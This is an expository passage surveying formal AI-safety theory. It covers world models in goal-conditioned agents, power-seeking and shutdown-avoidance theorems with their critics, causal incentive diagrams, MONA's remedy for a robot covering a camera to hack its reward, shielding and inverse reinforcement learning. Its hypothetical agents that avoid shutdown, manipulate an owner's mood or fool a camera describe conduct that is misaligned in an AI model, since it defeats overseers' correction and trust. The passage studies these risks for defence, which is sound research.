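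If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every policy is optimal for one-step goals, whatever those effects are. So we can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for a transition probability by looking only at a myopic agent's policy. The agent has to know which action gives it the best chance of reaching its goal, but it can choose that action without knowing how good the chance is.

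### A test on agents that break the assumptions

The assumption that δ holds for every goal is strong, since a realistic agent may do well on most goals but fail badly on a few. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that break the assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, using ten agents for each amount of experience. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents.

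The procedure still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and levelled off at 0.031 from depth 200. For agents with only 500 steps, it levelled off at about 0.155.

The error probably levelled off because the agents' own probability estimates were inaccurate. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the remaining error.

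However, these agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates, although the procedure was given only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the claim, that an agent trained without an explicit model would also have learned a model.

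### Agents that randomise

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions while keeping the goal input. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to choose its actions at random, which greatly changes what a given failure rate means. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k". The probabilities of these two outcomes sum to 1, so the robot succeeds half the time. No robot can succeed with probability greater than 1, so the coin-tossing robot has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on every one of these goals, even though it knows nothing about the rug.

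For this reason, Cifuentes has to require δ < 0.5. A deterministic agent can't hedge in this way, so the original theorem still gives a result at δ = 0.99. The new error bound is also somewhat worse. For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, it is 0.11 at δ = 0 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. Still, randomising doesn't allow an agent that does much better than coin-tossing to avoid learning about its environment.

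Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the formal language, "at most 5 successes in 10 attempts" has to list every possible order of successes and failures as a separate alternative. Goals with just two sequences are enough, such as "r successful crossings in a row, or one slip". On the rug, 21 successful crossings in a row have a probability of 0.109, 22 have a probability of 0.098, and one slip has a probability of 0.1. An optimal robot therefore pursues the crossings if r = 21 and the slip if r = 22. This switch alone implies that the probability of a successful crossing is between 0.897 and 0.901. For imperfect deterministic agents with δ < 0.5, the error shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, whereas the original bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

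### Average performance

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the failure rate for the worst goal with an average over the goals that the procedure uses, and also allows random choices. The main step is a formula for the regret on one either-or goal, measured as a share of the best achievable success rate. This regret equals the probability that the agent picks the wrong alternative, times the difference between the two success rates, divided by the larger rate. For k = 8 in the table above, a robot that wrongly picks the 26% alternative one time in ten has a regret of about 0.06. If the two alternatives had success rates of 49% and 51%, the same error rate would give a regret of only 0.004.

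Low average regret therefore means that the agent rarely chooses wrongly when one alternative is clearly better. It may often choose wrongly when the alternatives are nearly equal, but these errors occur only for k near the switching point, so they change the estimate very little.

Nayebi's version fits the agents in the 20-state experiment better, because those agents did well on average but failed at some goals. However, its guarantee is weaker. The error bound in the original theorem goes to zero as goal depth increases, for any δ below 1, whereas in Nayebi's version an average regret of 0.05 adds at least 0.05 to the bound at every depth. Nayebi's bound also covers only the average error over all transitions, so the estimates for a few transitions could be badly wrong.

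### Environments the agent can't fully see

Cifuentes proves that the theorem for random policies still holds when the agent sees only partial or noisy observations of the state. The result is strange, as he acknowledges, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent.

The result holds because the goals are still about the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually have driven from the hall towards the kitchen ten times, without noticing. Only its first action therefore matters, and to choose that correctly it has to know the probability of crossing the rug. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. Cifuentes also thinks the result might become false if slow success counted for less than fast success. I think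 these caveats leave the result with little relevance to real agents, because people rarely ask them to achieve unobservable goals with unlimited time.

Nayebi avoids the problem by using goals about observations. Each goal is a bet on what the agent will observe if it carries out a given series of actions, for example whether its camera will show the charger if it drives forward twice. The agent bets yes or no, carries out the actions, and succeeds if the bet was right. An agent with low average regret must choose the more likely answer in most bets that aren't close to even.

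Such bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below 50%. Nayebi constructs two environments that differ in some probabilities but have the same best bets, so even an optimal agent's bets can't be used to distinguish them. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. If the agent prefers the event to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% one, its choices imply a probability of around 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

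The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two rooms look identical, and driving forward leads to the charger 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. If the robot doesn't remember which room it entered, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret over the two rooms is at least a third. An agent with lower regret must therefore distinguish the two histories. This applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so the robot can forget which room it entered if no bet depends on it.

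### One policy and one reward

All of these results require an agent that accepts new goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) drop this requirement in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* and consider a single policy that is optimal for one known reward. The reward must depend only on the state and can't be the same in every state. The policy must be deterministic and memoryless.

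Harwood and colleagues use n for the number of *states* (not the depth of a goal) and m for the number of actions. They consider someone who initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, and prove that learning the optimal policy gives this person exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. One bit is enough to halve the range of possibilities. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or, with a minor condition, total reward over a fixed number of steps.

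Suppose a flat has only a hall and a kitchen, and a robot with two actions, A and B, gets a reward for being in the kitchen. If the optimal policy is to take A in the hall and B in the kitchen, then A must be more likely than B to get the robot from the hall to the kitchen, and B must be more likely than A to keep it there. Each comparison had an even chance of being true beforehand, so the policy provides two bits of information, as the formula predicts. But the policy doesn't determine the probabilities themselves. In the hall, A might work 90% of the time and B 80%, or A 2% and B 1%.

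The general proof uses a symmetry, which the four-cell corridor illustrates. If there is a reward in cell 4, the best policy is RRRR. If L and R then swap their effects in cells 1 and 3, LRLR produces the same movements that RRRR produced before. The reward depends only on where the robot is, so LRLR is now the best policy.

The same swap turns any environment in which RRRR is optimal into one in which LRLR is, and repeating it restores the original. The swap therefore pairs up the two sets of environments, and since it only exchanges some of the transition probabilities, the sets have the same size. This is true of any two of the 16 policies, so each is optimal in a sixteenth of all environments. Learning which policy is optimal cuts the possibilities by a factor of 16, which gives four bits of information. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ policies, so learning the optimal one gives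 log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

This assumes that ties for the best policy are rare enough to ignore. To show that they are, Harwood and colleagues treat the difference in return between two policies as a function of the transition probabilities. Functions of this type are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so they only need to find one environment where the two policies have different returns. In the environment they use, every action leads to a random state, except for one action that only one of the policies takes. That action leads straight to the state with the highest reward.

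The result is the same for any prior over environments that treats the actions alike, not only the uniform prior. A policy of this kind is a table with n entries and m options for each, so it takes n log₂ m bits to write down, and that is the most information it can provide under any prior. An optimal policy uses all of that capacity to carry information about the environment.

With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the earlier experiment, however, an optimal policy provides only about 46 bits. The environment has 100 state-action pairs, each with 19 free transition probabilities (the twentieth follows because they sum to 1), so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each of the 1,900 unknowns. An agent that takes goals with 50 attempts can give about six useful yes-or-no answers for each unknown, or more than 11,000 in total. A goal-conditioned policy can hold much more information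 because it contains a separate table for every goal.

Harwood and colleagues' formula applies even to a policy that maximises only the reward at the next step, provided the agent might start in any state. So a myopic policy does carry information about its environment. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, because a comparison such as "A works more often than B" excludes half of all environments without excluding any particular value for how often A works. A myopic agent therefore needs some knowledge of its environment, but not a usable world model.

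### What is lost without the goal input

The recovery procedure requires a policy that accepts either-or goals. Without one, someone could still watch the policy act and count how often each transition occurs, but that information would come from the environment, and watching a random policy would provide it too.

The remaining 46 bits depend on several conditions, one of which is that the observer knows the reward. In the flat with two rooms, suppose the robot is equally likely to want the hall or the kitchen. If it takes A in the hall, A could be the better way to get to the kitchen or to stay put. The policy then provides one bit about the environment instead of two.

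When rewards depend on actions, learning that a policy is optimal may provide no information about which environment the robot is in. For example, the trivial reward for LRLR rewards the actions LRLR takes, so LRLR is optimal in every environment with four states. The symmetry argument fails for such rewards because swapping the effects of two actions doesn't swap their rewards.

Harwood and colleagues also leave open the cases where the policy is only close to optimal, randomises, or uses memory. The first is a serious gap, since trained policies are rarely exactly optimal and the theorems for goal-conditioned agents do cover imperfect ones.

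An arbitrary policy is not guaranteed to contain any information about its environment, though it might happen to contain a detailed map. If someone picks "always turn left" without looking at the environment, the policy is equally compatible with all environments. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about theorems that represent an agent as if it had beliefs and preferences. It may be possible to find beliefs and preferences that fit a robot acting at random, but this doesn't mean the robot had to learn anything.

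The result therefore partly carries over. A policy that is competent at a wide range of long goals determines an approximate world model. A policy that is optimal for a single state-based reward determines only a limited set of comparisons, and a policy with no connection to performance determines nothing. The information comes from the policy's competence, and the goal input makes it possible to test that competence on many goals.

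### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if it means that a general agent must contain the information in a world model, regardless of how it was trained. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent must use a model to plan, and they say so explicitly.

The theorems can't establish that a policy is goal-directed in the sense of having an internal process that pursues outcomes, because they also apply to a lookup table. Someone who knows all the transition probabilities could use them to compute the best action for every history and every goal up to depth 101, store the results in a table, and then delete the probabilities. The probabilities could still be recovered by checking which actions the table gives for the either-or goals, even though the table does no planning. Evidence of an internal process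 that pursues outcomes has to come from elsewhere, such as probing a trained network for plans and maps.

The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. The theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the procedure recovers facts about that environment. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model, mistakes included, if the agent's choices were nearly optimal according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

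Even perfect transition probabilities, which predict the effects of actions, generally don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, as Nayebi points out. If the robot slipped while driving fast, they don't determine whether it would have slipped at that moment while driving slowly. They also don't always show which of two things that change together causes the other. An agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing this, but it may need to know it if the environment changes.

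## Safety results that assume an optimising agent

Recovering a world model from a policy requires a policy that does well at many goals. Much of the theory of AI safety makes a stronger assumption, that the agent always takes the action that is best for its reward. Researchers use this assumption to work out how the agent would behave, for example whether it would let people switch it off. How useful these results are for other policies depends on how much of each result still holds without the assumption.

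### One outcome on the left, three on the right

The best-known results of this kind concern power-seeking. Money, resources and staying alive help with almost any goal, so several writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have argued that most intelligent agents will pursue them. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises it in theorems about optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes.

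Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is in a hall with two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a cupboard, where the robot shuts down for good. The right door leads to a landing with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any of them. Only its final location matters, and the reward for each of the four possible final locations is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each location is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so an optimal robot goes right with probability 3/4.

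If the robot discounts later rewards, the landing's own reward matters too. Let C be the reward in the cupboard, L the reward on the landing and M the best reward in the three rooms. Up to a common factor, going left is worth C and going right is worth (1 − γ)L + γM. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, L is ½ on average and M is ¾, which gives

P(right) = ½ + γ/4

A robot with γ = 0 goes each way equally often, because it compares only the immediate rewards of the cupboard and the landing. The probability that it goes to the landing rises towards three quarters as γ approaches 1.

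Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the state under an optimal policy, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the result growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, the cupboard has a power of ½ and the landing has a power of ¾, so going right seeks power. (Seeking power isn't always optimal for most rewards. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.)

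The figure of three in four depends on the distribution of rewards. If the owner always gives the cupboard the highest reward, an optimal robot always goes left. To avoid relying on a distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its values among the states. Four different rewards fit the four final locations in 24 ways, of which 6 put the highest reward in the cupboard and 18 put it in a room. Under certain symmetry conditions, they prove that if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. The theory uses "most reward functions" in this sense throughout.

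They also prove that if an agent maximises average reward per step and could stay for ever in any of three or more states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a state of this kind, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. The same reasoning suggests that an optimal robot tends not to smash a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. Power in this sense is therefore not always dangerous.

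### Retargetability instead of optimality

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results on power to policies within a small margin of optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, went further and replaced optimality with retargetability. Their approach is easiest to see by trying several ways of choosing a door on all 24 arrangements of the rewards.

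| How the robot chooses | Chance of going right | Arrangements that favour right | Arrangements that favour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads for the best final location | 3/4 | 18 | 6 |
| heads for the worst final location | 3/4 | 18 | 6 |
| heads for a random final location | 3/4 | 24 | 0 |
| tosses a coin between the doors | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| always goes left | 0 | 0 | 24 |

An arrangement of rewards favours right if it makes the robot more likely to go right than left. The robot that heads for the worst location goes right as often as the optimal one, so the result can't depend on optimality.

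A way of choosing is *retargetable* from left to right if some swap of rewards turns every arrangement that favours left into one that favours right. For the optimal robot, swapping the cupboard's reward with that of any of the three rooms does this, and the three swaps always produce different arrangements. Each of the 6 arrangements that favour left therefore corresponds to 3 that favour right. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, in general, n such swaps guarantee at least n times as many arrangements that favour right as favour left.

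The robot that always goes left isn't retargetable, because swapping the rewards doesn't change its choice. The coin-tosser technically is retargetable, but only because it never favours left, and the theorem then gives only 0 ≥ 3 × 0. Turner and Tadepalli's example of random choice is a robot that picks its final location at random, which they distinguish from one that acts at random at each step. Except for choosers that never favour left, the result depends on the choice following the rewards when they move from one outcome to another.

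An unreliable robot can still be retargetable. Suppose a robot goes right with probability 0.7 when the best location is a room, and always goes left when it is the cupboard. It still favours right in 18 of the 24 arrangements, although it goes right only 52.5% of the time overall. If the probability of 0.7 falls to 0.4, the robot favours left in every arrangement and is no longer retargetable. The theorem therefore covers many imperfect agents, but it is about how many arrangements make one option more likely than the other, and it doesn't give the probability that the agent takes that option.

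Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to learning algorithms using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. Rewards elsewhere in the temple can't affect what it learns, so changing them can't make it leave. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and be rewarded according to the items it holds at the end. If it stays in the first room to collect a key, the key must be worth more than the sword in another room, so swapping their values would make it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to learn many different tasks.

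In these examples, retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. A finished policy with no goal input can't be retargeted. The theorem doesn't apply to a downloaded robot policy if the user knows nothing about its training, however competent the policy is. A user who knows that a retargetable process produced it can conclude that most rearrangements of the reward would have made power-seeking policies more likely than not. Whether this particular policy seeks power also depends on which reward its designers used.

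The result also depends on attaching rewards to outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first actions and dies unless it climbs down. If it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and rewards can attach to actions, four fifths of the arrangements favour one of the fatal actions. An agent that cares about outcomes would usually climb down, because there are far more outcomes to reach if it survives. The same count can therefore favour survival or death, depending on what the rewards describe. (The trivial reward, which pays a policy for whatever it does, is an extreme case of a reward on actions.)

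### Goals that fit the training data

People don't choose rewards at random, and training narrows down what an agent could have learned. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether agents still tend to seek power after training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and they consider every reward function that makes its behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

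Suppose the agent is in a new state from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and one of its actions shuts it down. The training data don't constrain the rewards of the new states, so any rearrangement of these rewards still fits the data. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly makes the agent avoid shutdown. This is because it would collect the high reward only once by shutting down, but many times by staying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training data favour staying on, which is 90% if n = 9.

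The discount factor γ has to be high enough that the repeated visits count for more than the single reward at shutdown. If the robot can reach a room on its second step and stay there, γ only has to exceed 0.5. If it can be there only every tenth step, γ has to exceed about 0.93. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Without this assumption, an agent that gets a negative reward for every step it stays on may have a good reason to shut down.

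The strongest assumption in these results is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from those that fit the training data. The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but it is not evidence that all the goals that fit are equally likely.

### Objections to counting reward functions

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the count depends too much on how one describes the environment. A designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states which the agent can move between but never leave. In the fork, the designer could divide the cupboard into ten corners and let the robot settle in any of them. An optimal robot with independent rewards would then go left with probability 10/13, or about 77%.

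If the number of available states predicts behaviour, designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding a place where agents can count sheep, which would add more states. If a sensible agent would instead value all ten corners of a room about equally, it would treat the room much like a single cupboard, and the number of states would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which seems right because rewards that people care about usually give similar values to similar states, whereas the count gives equal weight to every rearrangement of rewards among states.

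Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, whatever it would do if they were rearranged. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. That person would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it isn't luck that the values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making a crime any more likely.

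Another objection is about the meaning of power. An agent with more options can do more for whatever it values, including saving whales or helping people. Thorstad therefore distinguishes wanting options from wanting them enough to permanently disempower humanity for them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

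Turner has since become a critic of such counts. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, endorses a comparison with neural networks that learn addition. For a network trained on 992 four-digit sums, the functions that fit those sums but fail on most others vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly. Counting functions therefore suggests that the network will fail on new sums, but in practice such networks generalise. What matters is how likely training is to find each function. Turner includes both power-seeking papers among irrelevant counting arguments and regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems. (Turner is still worried about people deliberately building autonomous agents and giving them large projects.)

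These objections apply to the inference from "most rearrangements favour staying on" to "this trained agent will probably stay on", not to the proofs themselves. Krakovna and Kramar must assume that goals are chosen uniformly to make that inference.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more favourable assessment. It drops the Markov setting and allows any utility function over final outcomes. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense, but that many choices can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The prediction that agents will pursue power is more useful for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But the argument assumes the agent maximises expected utility, so it applies to a narrower class of decision-makers than Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does.

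### Incentives in a causal graph

Counting rewards is a way to reason about an agent whose objective is unknown. If the designer knows the objective, a *causal influence diagram* can show which parts of the world an optimal agent would have a reason to influence. The diagram is a graph of causes and effects, with separate kinds of node for the agent's actions, the utility it maximises and everything else.

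Suppose the robot's reward is a rating from its owner, which depends on how clean the floors are and on the owner's mood. The graph has arrows from the robot's action to the floors and, since the robot can play music, to the owner's mood. Arrows also run from the floors and the mood to the rating. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing it is a means to higher utility. This requires a path in the graph from the action through the variable to the utility. The robot may therefore have an incentive to influence the owner's mood as well as the floors.

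*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves graphical criteria for this and three other concepts, including the value of information, which concerns what an agent would benefit from observing before it acts. The criteria are sound and complete. If the graph lacks the required path, no optimal agent in any environment with that graph has the incentive. If the path exists, at least one such environment creates the incentive. A designer can use the criteria without knowing any probabilities.

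An earlier paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), explains why the definition requires that the agent can influence the variable. Previous definitions also included things that would help the agent but were beyond its control. Under those definitions, a robot that cleans better in dry weather could have an incentive to stop the rain.

Designers can use the graph to change an objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) considers "delicate" parts of the state, which the agent shouldn't try to manipulate. If the owner's mood no longer affects the reward, for instance because a dust meter replaces the rating, the robot has no instrumental control incentive over the mood.

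The robot may still affect its owner's mood. An optimal robot could annoy its owner by cleaning at night, because its reward no longer accounts for the annoyance. A suboptimal policy may also do things it has no incentive to do. If training with the old rating taught the robot to play cheerful music, it may keep playing it after the change, just as the overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. A policy may also never learn to act on an incentive that the graph shows. For an arbitrary policy, the graph shows only the incentives that the objective would give an optimising agent.

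*Agent Incentives* notes other limitations: the designer has to know the causal structure, the criteria don't show how strong an incentive is, and the diagrams are hard to use when causal relationships change over time. Knowing the causal structure is easier than it sounds, since designers often decide what an agent observes and what its reward depends on.

### Training one step at a time

An objective can also encourage undesirable plans that take several steps. Suppose a robot's reward depends on how clean the floors appear to a camera, and the robot has two steps. It can clean the hall for a reward of 4 and then the kitchen for a reward of 10. Or it can hang a cloth over the camera, which earns nothing at first, and then collect a reward of 20 because the camera detects no dirt. With γ = 0.9, cleaning returns 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 and covering the camera returns 0.9 × 20 = 18, so ordinary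 reinforcement learning favours covering the camera.

*MONA* (2025), whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes to train each action only on the score for that step:

score = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects. Suppose the overseer gives 9 for cleaning the hall, because the agent can clean the kitchen next, and 0 for hanging up the cloth, which has no obvious use. Cleaning the hall now scores 13 and hanging up the cloth scores 0. The 20 that would follow on the second step does not affect how training adjusts the first.

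The robot can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only where the overseer can see why an action is useful. If the overseer wrongly approves of the cloth, training will reinforce it. If the robot can fool the camera with a single action, it gets the full 20 immediately and the method doesn't help. *MONA* describes this as trading multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, which it describes as easier to deal with.

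The fork with the cupboard shows the same trade-off. A robot with γ = 0 goes each way equally often, so training on the next reward alone removes the general tendency to keep options open. But the tendency returns if an overseer approves of reaching the landing because it leads to three rooms. A purely myopic agent doesn't need a usable world model, but the overseer needs at least a rough one to give sensible approval.

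The method's guarantee concerns the training objective. A policy that maximises the one-step score won't give up immediate reward for a later reward unless the overseer's approval makes up for the loss. This is true however the policy works internally, even if it is a lookup table. But the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that training has only partly shaped. A network that learned long-term plans before this training may keep them, since an objective that gives no reason to learn a plan doesn't necessarily remove an existing one. The method therefore requires control over training, a competent overseer and successful optimisation, but it doesn't require the agent to start out pursuing a goal.

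### Shields and constraints

A *shield* is a separate program that prevents a policy from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step and lets it choose among them. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The second version suits an existing policy, which may not be able to accept a list of safe actions as input.

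To see how one constructs a shield, take the corridor with four cells again, but replace the wall to the right of cell 4 with a staircase. The floor is polished, so each move carries the robot one cell or two, and the robot can't control which. Cell 4 also slopes towards the stairs, so a robot there may fall whatever it does. Now work backwards from the stairs:

- Cell 4 is unsafe, because no action there rules out a fall.
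- In cell 3, R leads to cell 4 or the stairs, so the shield blocks it. L leads to cell 2 or cell 1.
- In cell 2, R may lead to cell 4, so the shield blocks it. L leads to cell 1.
- In cell 1, R leads to cell 2 or cell 3, so the shield allows both actions.

Cells 1, 2 and 3 each have at least one allowed action. Every allowed action leads to one of these three cells however far the robot slides, so a robot that starts in one of them never falls. This matches the definition in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), where a state is safe if some strategy keeps the agent in safe states whatever the environment does.

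The argument doesn't depend on why the robot chooses an action. It holds for RRRR, which heads for cell 4, for LRLR, which isn't uniquely optimal for any reward on cells, for a robot that moves at random, and for a robot that is trying to fall down the stairs. This is the only one of the four approaches whose guarantee applies unchanged to arbitrary policies.

Shielding requires someone to model the environment and specify what counts as unsafe. If the robot can sometimes slide three cells and the model omits this, the shield is wrong to allow R in cell 1. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the kind of policy matters again. A robot that moves at random may run into the mistake occasionally, whereas a capable optimiser with a high reward in cell 4 will tend to find and exploit it.

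The model can be easy to build for a simulated environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically from the code of a grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts. Its examples include a slippery cliff where the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and an environment where an adversary tries to catch the agent. This works because the rules of a grid world are already in its code, which is not true of a real flat. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites shields for harder cases, including partial observability, continuous environments and unknown dynamics.

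A strict shield can also be too cautious. In the corridor, it bans cell 4 even if the robot would slide off only once in a million visits. The tool for grid worlds can instead calculate the lowest achievable probability of ever touching lava and apply a threshold for acceptable risk. But if a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1%, a policy that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of an accident. So limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk for every policy unless the shield also tracks the risks the policy has already taken.

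*Constrained reinforcement learning* puts the limit into the training problem instead. The agent maximises expected return while keeping an expected cost within a limit, like the robot with the noise limit. A common method subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost and raises the penalty while the policy is over the limit. The agent can learn about costs from experience, so it needs no model of the environment in advance, but it may break the limit many times while it learns. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so the robot can be very loud one night if it is quiet for the rest of the week. The constraint is part of the training objective, so it doesn't restrict a policy that training failed to improve or one that came from somewhere else.

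Both approaches require someone to define what is unsafe. This is easy when the hazard is a staircase, but a rule against misleading the owner would need a definition of "misleading" that a program could check before every action.

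## Inferring a goal from behaviour and measuring goal-directedness

A shield works whatever a policy's goal is, but most methods for goal-directed agents require the agent's goal or reward to be known. Someone who has only watched the policy act has to infer it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward for agents that act, at least roughly, on one. It also returns a reward for policies that never had one, so researchers have developed separate measures of how well any goal explains a policy's behaviour.

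### Working backwards from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an environment and either a policy or a record of behaviour. Engineers use it to imitate experts, and sometimes to work out which task an old run demonstrates well. The reward only has to be useful for these purposes, which is easier than finding the goal an agent actually has.

The method also needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how the agent's reward leads to its policy. The simplest model is that the policy is optimal. *Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer. The agent takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the value of the action and β controls how reliably the agent picks the better one. (Another common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus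 for acting unpredictably.)

Suppose the robot in the four-cell corridor always goes right, and we assume it is optimal. A reward of 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere fits this behaviour, but so do rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four cells. If cell 4 were blocked, the robot would have no reason to move under the first reward function, but would go to cell 3 under the second.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish several kinds of ambiguity. Some are harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled. The disagreement about the blocked corridor matters more, but an observer could settle it by watching an optimal robot in enough different environments.

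An agent's mistakes can also help an observer infer its goal. In the flat, driving to the kitchen had an expected return of 8.46 and cleaning the hall had a return of 4. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 0.5 would drive about 90% of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate from the 90% that driving is worth about 4.4 more than cleaning the hall. An optimal robot would always drive, so the observer could learn only that driving is worth more.

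With enough data and the right value of β, this recovers how the agent's reward ranks every policy, not just which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a bonus for progress with a matching penalty for slipping back, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. As an example of the third, if driving across the rug works 90% of the time, a reward of 10 for getting across is equivalent to a reward of 9 for trying.

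None of this requires the policy to have had a reward. For any policy that gives every action some probability, we can set Q(s,a) to the logarithm of that probability, divided by β. If rewards may depend on actions, some reward function always produces these values. A robot that moves at random with arbitrary probabilities therefore gets a reward function that fits perfectly, and a robot that tosses a coin in every cell gets a constant one. If rewards may depend only on cells, the fit can be poor, since no such reward makes LRLR uniquely optimal, but an algorithm that searches for the best fit will still return a reward function.

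### Agents that may be irrational

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer who wants to infer a person's reward must also know how that person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the person's *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and that includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

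They show that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The robot that always goes right could be a competent planner rewarded for being in cell 4. It could also be an incompetent planner that is rewarded for avoiding cell 4 but always takes the worst action for that reward, or a planner that goes right whatever its reward is. All three behave the same way in every cell. Watching the robot in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the incompetent planner could take the worst action in all of them.

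Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation that fits the policy can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy, paired with a reward of zero, is about that short. Turning a competent planner with one reward into an incompetent planner with the opposite reward takes only two minus signs, so those two explanations are about equally long.

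Explanations that people would find reasonable are probably longer, because they have to specify how strong each bias is, and that takes information beyond the policy. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to include how much of each price was due to the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this part of their argument. The rest depends on using a sensible programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

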